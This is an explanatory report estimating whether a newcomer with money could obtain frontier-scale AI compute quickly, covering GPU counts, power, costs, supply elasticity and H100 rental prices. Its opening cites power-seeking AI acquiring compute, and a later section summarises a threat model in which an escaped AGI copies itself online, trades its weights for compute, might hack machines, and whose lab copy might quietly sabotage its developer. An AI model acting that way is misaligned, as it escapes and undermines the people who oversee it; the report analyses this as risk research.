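# Whether money can buy frontier-scale compute on short notice

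## What frontier-scale compute is, and how many chips, megawatts and dollars it takes

Compute is the capacity to carry out calculations, and frontier-scale compute is enough of it to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model comparable to the best current ones. AI calculations run mostly on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that perform many multiplications and additions at once. Nvidia makes most of the GPUs that AI companies use, and its H100, H200, B200 and B300 are successive versions. Training a leading AI model takes tens or hundreds of thousands of these chips working together for weeks or months. It is an open question whether a newcomer with a very large sum of money, but without chips, supplier relationships or a record as a large customer, could get that much compute on short notice, meaning within about six months of having the money.

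Research on AI risk gives one reason to ask whether money can buy frontier-scale compute on short notice. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2022) considered what would happen if AI systems sought power that their developers did not want them to have. He argued that getting power is not a trivial step from seeking it, partly because a system trying to become more capable may need data, trial and error, and compute. He wrote that such a system could buy, rent, hack or manufacture compute, and that it matters how easily it could do so.

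A rich company entering the field faces the same sellers and queues, and so does a government that wants its own model. These buyers differ mainly in whether the sellers are willing, or allowed, to deal with them.

### Five routes to compute

The routes open to a newcomer differ mostly in how much already exists on the day the money arrives.

The easiest way to get compute is to rent a small amount. Cloud companies charge by the GPU-hour (one GPU for one hour). They sell on-demand capacity, which the customer can drop at any time, and reserved capacity, which the customer contracts for months or years ahead. The largest sellers are the hyperscalers, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Newer companies that mainly rent out GPUs, such as CoreWeave and Nebius, are called neoclouds.

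Leasing a whole cluster is a different transaction, though the seller may be the same. A cluster is a group of chips connected by a network fast enough for all of them to train one model together. A lease can give a newcomer a finished frontier-scale cluster immediately, if an owner has one free or is willing to give one up.

A buyer can also order chips, from Nvidia or from a company that assembles servers. The buyer then owns the hardware, but has to wait for delivery and needs somewhere to install it. Building a data center provides that space, but requires land, cooling equipment and a power supply. A newcomer can also take over an existing place in the queue by acquiring a company that has a cluster, or by offering it shares or a joint venture in exchange for the use of its machines.

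A developer can be at the frontier without owning chips. Some leading developers work mainly on rented cloud capacity, according to *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI. Others, such as Google DeepMind, get an allocation from a parent company. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, rents some of its capacity from Google, a competitor.

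### Why scattered GPUs do not add up to a cluster

Collecting 30,000 GPUs a few at a time from dozens of sellers mostly does not work for a single large training run.

In each step of training, the GPUs process a batch of text and work out how to change every parameter of the model. Parameters are the adjustable numbers that make up a model, and large models have hundreds of billions or more. The GPUs then have to pool their results so that they all start the next step from the same updated model. For a model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, the updates from one step come to two terabytes, which would take about 27 minutes to send over a 10-gigabit-per-second internet connection. Inside a good cluster, a step takes seconds because each GPU has its own link of several hundred gigabits per second and handles only part of the total. If the slow connection linked half the GPUs to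 the rest, all of them would be idle nearly all the time.

Some developers train across several sites, using dedicated fibre and methods that reduce the traffic between them, but each site is already a large cluster. Scattered GPUs can still answer users' requests, generate training data or run small experiments, because none of these jobs needs more than a few machines at once. A newcomer can therefore use its first thousand rented GPUs for these jobs, but not as a thirtieth of a frontier training run.

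### From operations to GPUs, megawatts and dollars

The usual measure of a training run is the total number of operations (single multiplications or additions) that the chips perform. A standard approximation puts it at six operations for each parameter and each token, a token being a word or a piece of one. The number of GPU-hours then follows from the speed of the chip:

GPU-hours = operations / (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600)

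Peak speed is measured in operations per second, and 3,600 is the number of seconds in an hour. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that a training run achieves. It is well below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips.

A run of 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) takes 29,000 H100s about 100 days, or 2,400 hours. An H100 peaks at about 10^15 operations a second with 16-bit numbers, and 40% is a reasonable utilisation for a competent team. At that rate, each GPU performs 1.44 × 10^18 useful operations an hour, so the run takes about 70 million GPU-hours.

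An H100 draws about 700 watts at full load, or roughly 1.4 kilowatts including its share of the rest of the server, the network and the cooling. The cluster therefore needs about 40 megawatts (MW), as much as some 30,000 American homes. The electricity is cheap by comparison, at about $8 million for the whole run if a kilowatt-hour costs 8 cents. If power delays a newcomer, it will be because 40 MW is hard to find in one place rather than because of the price.

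H100 rents rose and fell during 2026, so the table uses $2 and $4 per GPU-hour as round figures for a low and a high rent.

| Operations in the run | GPU-hours | H100s for 100 days | Power | Cost at $2 | Cost at $4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 69 million | 29,000 | 40 MW | $140 million | $280 million |
| 3 × 10^26 | 208 million | 87,000 | 120 MW | $420 million | $830 million |
| 10^27 | 694 million | 290,000 | 400 MW | $1.4 billion | $2.8 billion |
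| 1.5 × 10^27 | 1.04 billion | 434,000 | 600 MW | $2.1 billion | $4.2 billion |

Every column of the table depends on the assumptions. An inexperienced team that manages only 25% utilisation needs 46,000 GPUs for the smallest run. A B200 has a little over twice the peak speed of an H100, so about 13,000 would be enough at 40% utilisation. Training with 8-bit numbers roughly doubles the peak speed again on these chips, at some risk to the model's quality. A buyer in a hurry can finish sooner by using more chips, but 10^26 operations in 30 days takes 96,000 H100s, and a cluster of that size is much harder to find than one of 29,000.

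The dollar columns probably understate what a newcomer would pay. They are calculated as if a provider would rent out 29,000 GPUs for exactly 100 days at the hourly price it charges for a handful. A provider that insists on a one-year contract charges for 8,760 hours instead of 2,400, which raises the bill for the same cluster from $140 million to about $510 million at the low rent, or from $280 million to a little over $1 billion at the high one. The newcomer can use the cluster for something else in the remaining nine months, but needs the money or credit before training starts.

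### How large current training runs are

For a long time, outsiders mostly had to guess whether frontier scale was near the top or the bottom of that table, though companies occasionally disclosed a figure. Anthropic said in early 2025, in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and that later models would be much bigger. This is consistent with the formula, by which $30 million at $2 an hour buys 15 million H100-hours, or about 2 × 10^25 operations.

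Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year used fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). He added that public estimates had typically been too high.

Kaplan's figure covers both pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, and the later stage of reinforcement learning, in which it practises tasks and receives a reward for good results. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Sam McCandlish of Anthropic clarified this on Twitter. A total for pretraining alone would mean much less, because reinforcement learning has become a large part of the work. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* gives an example from Kaplan's data, in which three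 successive versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same pretraining performance but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities. In 2025 Epoch AI, in a joint article with writers from Google DeepMind, estimated that compute for reinforcement learning was growing about tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- to fivefold a year for pretraining.

The pseudonymous backslashN saw the disclosure as bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters, since a cluster too small to monitor might soon be enough to train a dangerous model. Vladimir Nesov, who has published detailed estimates of training compute, replied that the word "most" in Kaplan's sentence allows that Anthropic's largest models used more. He thinks Mythos and Fable could well have, and probably Opus 5.5 too. He uses 3 × 10^26 operations as a possible figure for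 Fable 5.0, and guesses that a still larger model, whose pretraining Anthropic has postponed until January 2027, would take about 1.5 × 10^27.

Nesov halved his earlier estimate for the smaller Opus 4 models, to about 25,000 H100s' worth of compute. His revised guess is that such a model uses 450 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 60 tokens per parameter, or 27 trillion tokens in total. At six operations per parameter per token, training would have taken about 7 × 10^25 operations, just under Kaplan's line. These are an outsider's inferences from prices and published charts, and he had just had to revise them by a factor of two, but they fit what Anthropic has disclosed.

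In 2026, 10^26 operations seems to have been enough for a very good model. The very best probably took a few times more, and the largest developers seem to be heading for 10^27. Frontier-scale compute therefore runs from about 30,000 H100s, or half as many B200s, to about 300,000 H100s. The low end is no longer unusual, though until 2024 there was probably no training cluster much larger than 30,000 H100s. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since xAI's data center Colossus 1 opened in August 2024, which amounts to roughly a ninefold increase by June 2026.

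### What a developer needs besides the final run

The final training run is the most visible part of making a model. Before that run, researchers test changes to the model's design, data and training method on a smaller scale. Some of these tests fail, and some full-size runs go wrong partway and have to restart from a saved copy.

The best public estimate, from Epoch AI, is that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, and that only about $500 million of it, or 10%, went to the final training runs of models it released, such as GPT-4.5. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data (text that one model writes to train another), basic research and other development work.

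This estimate covers one company in one year, and both its numerator and denominator are uncertain. Epoch AI combined press reports of OpenAI's total compute expenses with its own estimate of what each released model would have cost to train on cloud capacity. It left out "derisking runs", the trial runs before a final run. In another analysis, Epoch AI cites two reported components of the 2024 total, $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, and says it is unclear what they cover. Using $4 billion as the total would put the share of final runs at 12 or 13%, which changes little.

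If a newcomer had to work in the same proportions, a model trained with 10^26 operations would require 10^27 operations in all. That is 700 million GPU-hours on H100s, which would cost between $1.4 billion and $2.8 billion. Buying this compute would be easier than buying the compute for a single run of that size, because most experiments fit on small clusters and can run in several places at once.

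A newcomer may not have to work in the same proportions. OpenAI spent most of its money finding out what works. Epoch AI notes that a competitor who learns this from the frontier could reproduce the results for a fraction of the original cost. Competitors can learn from published papers, openly available models and, above all, staff who have done it before. They can also use distillation, in which a smaller model learns to imitate a stronger one whose developer has already paid for most of the compute. In an early example that Epoch AI describes, DistilBERT kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the teacher's training compute. DistilBERT was a small language model from 2019, and nobody should expect the same ratio at the frontier.

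On the other side, a company that only copies has no way to get ahead, and even copying needs some experiments, because a recipe that suits one company's data and chips may not suit another's. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts the relation between people and experiments in a formula, which he takes from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ (labor)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

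Progress requires both researchers to come up with ideas and compute to test them. With these exponents, a team that matches a leading laboratory in talent but has a tenth of its research compute progresses at about 35% of the laboratory's rate. The exponents are a modelling choice, not a measurement. Still, a newcomer who secures only enough chips for one training run, with none for experiments, has to make that single attempt with untested settings.

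Serving users also takes compute. Producing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a third of what training on one takes. Nesov's hypothetical model with 450 billion parameters would have to produce about 80 trillion tokens before serving it had used as many operations as training it. A hundred million users at 10,000 tokens a day each would reach that total in under three months. Serving them would take more hardware than the operation count suggests, because chips usually reach a lower utilisation when they generate text than when they train. A buyer needs nearly all of this serving capacity only to run a business, not to use the model privately.

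Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023, according to Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. At the rents in the table, a training run of 10^26 operations costs between 1/70 and 1/35 of that quarter's spending. A newcomer can therefore consider matching one of Anthropic's models without matching the company's total spending.

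The chips for one such run also make up a small part of what exists. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20 to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, and that adding the AI labs inside Google and Meta probably still leaves the total under half. Companies that are not training frontier models therefore hold much of the world's AI compute. They are mostly using it for something else or have promised it to others, so a newcomer may not be able to get it.

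### Why the price of a capability falls while the frontier moves on

These figures are for 2026. The compute needed to reach a given level of capability keeps falling as researchers find better training methods and data. The rate is uncertain. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a common scale of capability and difficulty, and uses it to estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take 1.7 × 10^25 a year later. Training it in 100 days would then require 4,800 H100s instead of 29,000, and would cost $23 million to $46 million instead of $140 million to $280 million.

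*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) models how such gains affect the gap between large and small developers. In the model, an investment of *i* dollars buys a compute budget *b* = f_h(*i*), where f_h represents the price performance of the hardware. That budget yields a performance *p* = f_a(*b*), where f_a represents the efficiency of the algorithms, so *p* = f_a(f_h(*i*)). Both functions rise over time.

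The investment needed to reach a given level of performance falls each year, so more actors can afford it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. Their example is an image classifier with 93% accuracy on a standard test, which cost over $1,000 to train in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance that a given investment buys also rises, which they call the performance effect. This benefits everyone, including the developers who already spend the most, so the leader stays ahead of newcomers. The gap closes by itself only where performance has a ceiling. For example, once a classifier of handwritten digits is right more than 99% of the time, a bigger budget adds almost nothing.

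The model assumes that everyone has equal access to new methods. Pilz and colleagues recognise that this overstates small developers' access, since companies keep many of their improvements secret. It is hard to say how much of the progress is public. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the published methods and public datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over the period, and better model recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold in six years, or a little under twofold a year, far below Ho and colleagues' figure of sixfold a year.

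The difference is partly because Patel and Han looked only at pretraining. It may also be partly because their runs were small, using at most 10^19 operations, a ten-millionth of a frontier run. Many improvements do little at small scale and a lot at large scale. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives an example with invented numbers, in which a design change makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 operations and 4 times as efficient at 10^25. Davidson's subject is whether AI research could speed itself up, but the same pattern also limits the access effect, because a buyer who can afford only a small cluster gets less out of a discovery than one with a large cluster.

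If the compute needed falls sixfold a year, a newcomer who spends six months assembling hardware would need about 12,000 H100s instead of 29,000 to match today's 10^26 models, provided it has the new methods. But over those six months, the best models would improve by about half the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, on the trend that Ho and colleagues found.

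## Economic arguments about whether a higher bid can obtain scarce compute

Over a few months, spending more can add little new compute, but it can shift existing compute from one user to another. A newcomer who wants 29,000 H100s within six months will mostly get chips that someone else is using or was about to receive. Whether a higher bid works therefore depends on how many users would give up their chips at that price, and on whether the owners would do business with a buyer they don't know.

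### Why a higher price produces few new chips

Supply elasticity is the percentage change in the quantity sellers supply divided by the percentage change in price. If the price rises by 10% and sellers supply 5% more, the elasticity is 0.5. If the elasticity is zero, sellers supply the same quantity at any price.

Over six months, the price elasticity of supply for new AI chips is close to zero. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) calls the supply chain inelastic because the barriers to entry are high and supply is difficult to increase quickly. Most advanced chips come from one manufacturer, TSMC, which depends on lithography machines that only ASML makes. Those machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop, so even doubling the price of a GPU would not create a second supplier of them within months.

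The supply of chips for rent can be much more elastic than the supply of new ones, as long as some machines are idle. Miners of the cryptocurrency Pearl created a small natural experiment in May 2026, when they began renting cheap GPUs on the marketplace vast.ai. *The Usefulness Gap in Proof-of-Useful-Work* (Basu, 2026) reports that the share of about 2,000 budget machines in use rose from 57% to 94%, and the median price rose by 38%. That is 65% more machines rented at a 38% higher price, or a supply elasticity of about 1.7. Prices for data center GPUs, which the miners mostly did not rent, rose by 15% over the same period, so Basu attributes only 23 percentage points of the increase to mining.

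The miners got about 740 machines cheaply because 860 had been idle. Once 94% of the machines are in use, the next large buyer has to take them from existing users. These machines were also consumer cards renting for around 15 cents an hour, which are no use for a frontier training run.

### How far a large purchase raises the price

Larger GPUs had no such slack in early 2026. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that also helps AI companies find clusters to rent, reported in *The Great GPU Shortage* that on-demand capacity had sold out for every type of GPU. In a sold-out market, a newcomer gets GPUs only if other users stop renting them. How far the price has to rise to make them stop depends on their demand elasticity, the percentage fall in the quantity they want divided by the percentage rise in price.

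A simple model shows the size of the effect. Suppose there are F uncommitted GPUs, all of them in use at a price P₀, and that at any other price P the existing users want F × (P/P₀)^(−e) of them, where e is their demand elasticity. A newcomer takes q GPUs. The price then has to rise until the others want only the F − q that remain:

F × (P/P₀)^(−e) = F − q

P/P₀ = (F/(F − q))^(1/e)

With F = 300,000 and e = 0.5, taking 100,000 GPUs leaves the others with two thirds of what they had and multiplies the price by 2.25. Taking 200,000 leaves them with one third and multiplies the price by 9. At a starting price of $2 per GPU-hour, 100,000 GPUs for 100 days would cost about $1.1 billion instead of $480 million, and 200,000 would cost $8.6 billion instead of $960 million. The 29,000 H100s needed for a run of 10^26 operations would cost only 23% more than at the starting price.

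The result is very sensitive to the elasticity. The table gives the factor by which the price is multiplied, again for a pool of 300,000.

| Demand elasticity of the other users | Newcomer takes 29,000 | Newcomer takes 100,000 | Newcomer takes 200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.7 | 7.6 | 243 |
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 2.25 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.7 | 3.9 |
| 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.4 | 2.5 |

No estimate of e exists for GPU clusters. The nearest substitutes are studies of demand for ordinary cloud machines, which Hull and Sattath (2026) collected in *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use*. One of these, *Price Elasticity in the Enterprise Computing Resource Market* by Jiang, Lee and Zomaya, found an elasticity of 1.2 for Amazon's public cloud in 2013. Another found averages between 0.63 and 0.94, and a third found about 0.5. Jiang, Lee and Zomaya also studied businesses that buy or rent whole servers, which is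 closer to leasing a cluster, and found their demand to be extremely inelastic.

Demand for language models also gives a rough guide to how demand for compute responds to price. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, estimate that the short-run price elasticity of demand for language models is just above one. Demand for compute should be less elastic, because compute is only part of what a user pays for. If compute makes up half the price of a model, a 10% rise in compute rents adds 5% to that price and reduces use by a little over 5%, so the elasticity for compute is about 0.5.

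So 0.5 is a defensible guess, but the figure could be much lower during a shortage. SemiAnalysis found that in early 2026, customers with on-demand GPUs would not return them to the pool despite the price increases, possibly because they doubted they could get them back later. If customers generally behave this way, the top row of the table applies, and 200,000 GPUs are not for sale at any realistic price. Users can respond more to higher prices over six months than over a few weeks, for example by switching to smaller models.

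### Contracts, preferred customers and connected clusters

The pool of 300,000 uncommitted GPUs is an assumption, and the price depends heavily on it. If only 40,000 were uncommitted, taking 29,000 of them would multiply the price by 13. Contracts tie up most of the world's AI chips, so the uncommitted pool may well be small.

A buyer can still obtain a chip that is under contract, because the holder can sublet it or accept a payment to give it up. *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*, a December 2026 article in The Information, cites brokers who saw signs that some startups had committed to more than they needed. Such a startup may accept less than it is paying for its servers. A company whose paying customers depend on its servers will want far more than the rent, since it would also lose those customers' business.

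Contracts also expire. If they last two or three years and their end dates are spread evenly, between a sixth and a quarter of them end in any six months. Longport's *算力 “阶级森严”?*, a second-hand account of reporting by The Information, describes cloud companies raising prices when startups' contracts expire, or moving the capacity to customers who will pay more. A newcomer with a high bid would rely on capacity being freed this way.

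Sellers also care who is bidding, whereas the model assumes that they take the highest bid. A provider that has borrowed money to buy GPUs needs a customer who will still be paying in three years, and would rather not annoy one who will later want ten times as many GPUs. The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that CoreWeave raised its prices by more than 20% towards the end of 2025 and began requiring three-year contracts from smaller customers, up from one year. Renting 29,000 GPUs for three years at $2 an hour each costs $1.5 billion, eleven times the cost of the 100 days that a training run needs. Most startups can't meet those terms.

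In *Possible Futures for Cloud Cost Models*, Sochat and Milroy (2025), of the US Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, write from the perspective of a small customer that getting cloud capacity often takes special connections, large sums of money or meetings in person to settle a contract. Even an approved request does not guarantee machines. In one of their studies, a cloud provider charged them $4,000 while they waited for the rest of a cluster, which it never delivered. They suspect that cloud providers rank customers by reputation and spending, but they cannot see how.

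A newcomer with a billion dollars would get a meeting with a seller, but it would be competing with customers the seller already knows. Digital Today, also drawing on The Information, reports that clouds have limited GPUs for smaller customers as demand from large developers such as Anthropic rises. Even large developers cannot simply pay the list price. Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley* (2026) describes executives stepping in personally and bitter rivals forming alliances in October 2026. Executives would have little reason to do that if the posted price determined who got the chips.

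Finally, the formula treats GPUs as interchangeable, which they are not for a single large training run. If the 300,000 uncommitted GPUs are in 300 separate clusters of 1,000, a newcomer who needs 29,000 connected GPUs can use none of them. Few owners have a cluster that large, so the newcomer must negotiate a price with one of them. An owner who rents its cluster to others at $4 per GPU-hour will want at least the $280 million it would earn in 100 days, plus the cost of moving those users elsewhere. If the run is worth $1 billion to the newcomer, any price between the owner's minimum and $1 billion leaves both better off. They may still fail to agree, and the newcomer has only a handful of other owners to ask.

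### Whether the price of a training run is fictitious

One argument that money cannot buy frontier-scale compute on short notice is based on the lack of this market. If no provider will rent out 29,000 connected GPUs for 100 days at the hourly rate, a developer cannot get a run of 10^26 operations for $140 million and has to build its own cluster.

Building costs far more. An eight-GPU H100 server cost $400,000 to $500,000 in 2023, according to *Largest AI model (in terms of compute) in 2 years*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. At that price, servers for 29,000 GPUs would cost between $1.45 billion and $1.8 billion, at least ten times the $140 million. Buildings, cooling and power connections might add half as much again, bringing the total to about fifteen times the $140 million or more.

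The argument is right about how much money the newcomer has to raise, and the three-year contract leads to nearly the same figure. It is less convincing about what the run costs, because after 100 days the builder still owns a cluster with several years of use left. If the builder can use or sell that time, it recovers most of the money, though less each year as better chips come out.

The lack of a provider selling this compute at an hourly rate also does not mean that a developer must build its own cluster, because it can lease one that someone else has built, as Anthropic did with Colossus 1. That lease refutes the claim that nobody will give up a frontier-scale cluster, though one deal between two AI companies does not show that a market exists. The claim is strongest for the largest training runs. At 290,000 H100s, the owner of every suitable cluster may already be using it to train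 its own model.

Some startups lease compute from clouds and resell it to customers who want to run models. The Information's *AI Inference Startups Are Quietly Buying Their Own Chips* reports that some of them began buying chips when they could no longer find enough compute to lease. This supports the premise that buyers can fail to find enough compute to rent, even when they are much smaller than a frontier developer. Buying chips is little help to a newcomer in a hurry, since it usually takes longer than six months.

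### Whether a high bid can displace other users

The opposing argument is that a high enough bid draws capacity away from the users who value it least. A newcomer would have to outbid only those users, such as a company that generates advertising images at a thin margin, and not Anthropic. Demirer and colleagues found that demand for language models varies widely between applications, so many users would probably stop renting well before the price reached what a frontier developer would pay.

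The number of low-value users left to outbid depends on who else has been bidding. Speakers at a panel that The Information held on GPU demand described a renewed bidding war after a brief reprieve, in which frontier developers and hyperscalers can absorb the cost and startups struggle. Each round of bidding removes some low-value users, so those who remain when a late newcomer arrives have good reasons to stay. In the model, this means a smaller F and a lower e. Depending on how tight the market is that month, a billion dollars could buy anything from a cluster to very little.

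The existing supply of chips also limits what a higher bid can obtain. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had 20 to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, so taking all the rest would have increased their combined total only three- to fivefold. A developer that wanted to repeat its latest training run with a hundred times the hardware could not do so within months at any price, because not enough chips would exist.

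The same 2023 Effective Altruism Forum post was an early attempt to estimate what a very large sum would buy. Its author, a hardware engineer new to AI chips, wrote it in a little over ten hours as a test for a research job. The author estimated that $10 billion spent immediately on hardware would buy 100,000 to 200,000 H100s, and that the largest training run this would make possible within two years would use about 10^27 operations, with a range from 3 × 10^26 to about 4 × 10^27.

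The post assumes that no seller has $10 billion of AI chips in stock, that delivering them all takes at least several months and perhaps more than a year, and that the final run starts about a year after the purchase. The author did not expect to get the chips by outbidding anyone, and the post uses ordinary prices, although the order would have taken 18 to 36% of the 550,000 H100s that Nvidia expected to ship that year. If the formula above applied to those chips, with e = 0.5, the order would have raised their price by a factor of 1.5 to 2.5, and $10 billion would have bought fewer.

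The estimate is now mainly of historical interest. In 2023 the buyer was trying to get about ten times as many chips as OpenAI had used for GPT-4, which is harder than matching the frontier. By 2026, 30,000 H100s were enough to train a very good model, so the post's pessimism about timing no longer directly applies.

### Paying with a model instead of cash

The owner of a cluster may want something other than money. In *Rogue AGI Embodies Valuable Intellectual Property*, Xu and Shulman (2021) imagine that a company, Alpha, spends a trillion dollars training Alice, an artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI with abilities about as broad as a human's. Alice then escapes by copying itself onto the internet. Measured in ordinary resources, Alpha is between a hundred and a million times richer than Alice. But Alice has its own weights (the model's parameters), which are what the trillion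 dollars paid for. Xu and Shulman compare Alice to an employee who leaves a trillion-dollar hedge fund with $100 million and knowledge of its trading strategies. The cash is 0.01% of the fund, but the employee may be taking closer to 10% of its value.

Alice could sell its weights to Beta, a rival that would otherwise have to train its own model. Xu and Shulman assume that a monopoly on the model is worth one to three times the training cost, that competition with Alpha halves the profits, and that Beta gets 10 to 50% of the market. They conclude that Beta should be willing to pay between $50 billion and $1.5 trillion. The lower figure follows from their assumptions, but the upper one should be $750 billion, because competition cuts the $3 trillion monopoly value to $1.5 trillion and Beta gets at most half of that. Even $50 billion would pay for many training runs at 2026 prices.

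Beta pays in money in this example, but a developer that buys models usually controls chips too and could offer chips instead. A developer with 100,000 H100s that each earn $2 an hour makes $1.75 billion a year. If a better model raised the hourly rate to $4, the developer could trade 29,000 of its H100s for the model and still earn $2.5 billion a year from the rest. It would earn more with fewer GPUs, whereas a cash buyer would have to compensate it for every GPU taken.

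Readers of the post objected to several steps. Ben Pace pointed out that adding a second seller can cut profits by much more than half, because the two can undercut each other until prices fall to the cost of production. Xu replied that in theory this cost is very low for software, and that he had looked for data on what happens in practice but found none. Later evidence from Demirer and colleagues is mildly in Xu's favour. They found that models differ in quality and purpose and that none dominates across uses, which gives sellers some protection from a price war.

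A commenter, Pattern, noted that the argument assumes a legal market, when an escaped AI could also break into other people's computers. Donald Hobson objected to measuring the two sides by their resources, because money and equipment can be stolen or sabotaged. Daniel Kokotajlo agreed, and added that the copy of Alice still at Alpha might refuse to cooperate or quietly undermine the company's plans. These objections suggest that Alice might not need to buy compute. Kokotajlo's point also bears on the risk that Beta could copy the weights and then not pay. If Alice can decide how well its copies work, Beta has a reason to pay.

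Another commenter, Hoagy, questioned the hedge fund analogy. Xu and Shulman had calculated that an employee who started with a 10,000th of the fund's capital and grew it twice as fast would catch up in 13 years. Hoagy replied that if this means returns of 10% a year against 5%, it would take about 189 years. A manager's capital can grow much faster when investors move money to it from other managers, and Hoagy gave the asset manager BlackRock as an example. Similarly, a newcomer can gain compute far more quickly from existing owners than by building up its own.

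A newcomer with only money has no model to trade for compute, but an established developer that is short of chips does, as does an AI with a copy of its own weights. This trade is worth most when compute is scarcest. Xu and Shulman expect that investors who see AGI coming would bid up the price of servers, perhaps until renting enough of them to train the most powerful model took most of the world's wealth. As server prices rise, a given sum of cash buys less, but an existing model also becomes more expensive to replace, so the price of its weights rises too.

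## What rental prices and availability show, 2023 to December 2026

GPU rental prices are the most frequently published evidence of how tight the compute market is, but they are hard to interpret because most large rentals are private deals between a provider and one customer. In July 2026, CF Benchmarks (2026), which designs price indices, wrote that no single transparent reference price for renting H100s was widely established. Several companies now publish reference prices, but their figures for the same chip can differ by a third.

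### List prices, surveys and completed deals

The simplest measure is the list price that a cloud company posts for on-demand GPUs. SemiAnalysis found that providers usually leave this price unchanged for long periods. They lower it if too many GPUs are idle, and raise it if they expect to stay full at a higher price. Between price changes, the share of GPUs in use still varies. A list price therefore shows what a few GPUs would cost, but not whether any are available. It also often changes only after contract prices have moved.

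Customers may pay much less than the list price. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October 2026 the median of 36 advertised H100 rates was $3.53 an hour, while an index of completed rentals at neoclouds was $2.74. The $0.79 gap is only a rough guide to the discount because the two measures use different data and periods. The index also gives more weight to high-volume rentals, and large customers often pay less.

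SemiAnalysis surveys more than 100 providers, buyers and sellers each month about the price of an H100 on a one-year contract. It publishes the range from the 25th to the 75th percentile and checks the answers against transaction data and deals it arranges itself. The contract length is fixed, so the figure does not change merely because customers switch to longer or shorter terms. The survey also covers more of the market than on-demand prices do, since most rentals last six months or more. However, many respondents have a stake in the price. The largest AI developers also mostly sign for four or five years, so a one-year price is a poor guide to what they pay.

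Ornn, a company that sells data on compute prices, has an index of spot prices, meaning rents for GPUs available now on short terms. Chowdhry (2026), in *Intercontinental Exchange and Ornn Launching Suite Of GPU Compute Futures Contracts*, says the index tracks these prices using only recorded transactions, so it reflects what customers paid rather than what sellers asked. The drawback is that it leaves out buyers who tried to rent GPUs and couldn't get any.

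Longer contracts usually cost less per hour. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* (September 2026) puts the hourly price of an H100 14% lower on a one-year contract than on a one-month contract, and 32% lower on a three-year contract. For a B200, the discounts are 2% and 31%. These are analysts' estimates, not offers a customer could accept, but they are a good reason not to compare a three-year contract price from one month with a spot price from another.

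### H100 rents from 2023 to spring 2026

In 2023, when H100s were new and scarce, renting one on a one-year contract cost about $3 an hour. Over the next two years, providers installed many more of them and cut prices to keep them in use. One-year rents reached a low in October 2025 and then rose, although many people in the industry had expected them to drop further as Nvidia's faster Blackwell chips, which include the B200 and B300, became available.

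The table gives prices per GPU-hour from SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. The composite combines the survey with prices from clouds and marketplaces.

| Period | One-year contract | On-demand | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | $2.70–3.40 | – | – |
| Second half of 2023 | $2.65–3.30 | – | $6.62 |
| April–June 2024 | $2.20–2.50 | $3.90 | $4.77 |
| April–June 2025 | $1.80–2.10 | $2.50–3.00 | $3.34 |
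| October 2025 | $1.45–1.95 | $2.20–3.00 | $2.84 |
| January 2026 | $1.50–2.05 | $2.20–3.00 | $2.82 |
| February 2026 | $1.80–2.35 | Sold out | $2.83 |
| March 2026 | $2.00–2.70 | Sold out | $2.80 |
| April 2026 | $2.10–2.70 | Sold out | – |

The middle of the one-year range rose 38%, from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. SemiAnalysis attributes this mainly to demand for AI coding tools, agents that carry out long tasks, and image and video generation. Supply also fell short of what providers had planned. Memory chips had become so expensive that server makers raised their prices, by more than their own costs had risen, and some cloud companies delayed or abandoned new clusters.

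The composite hardly moved over the same months, probably because it gives the most weight to hyperscalers, whose posted prices tend to change slowly. Anyone following only the composite would have missed the shortage in February, when on-demand H100s sold out.

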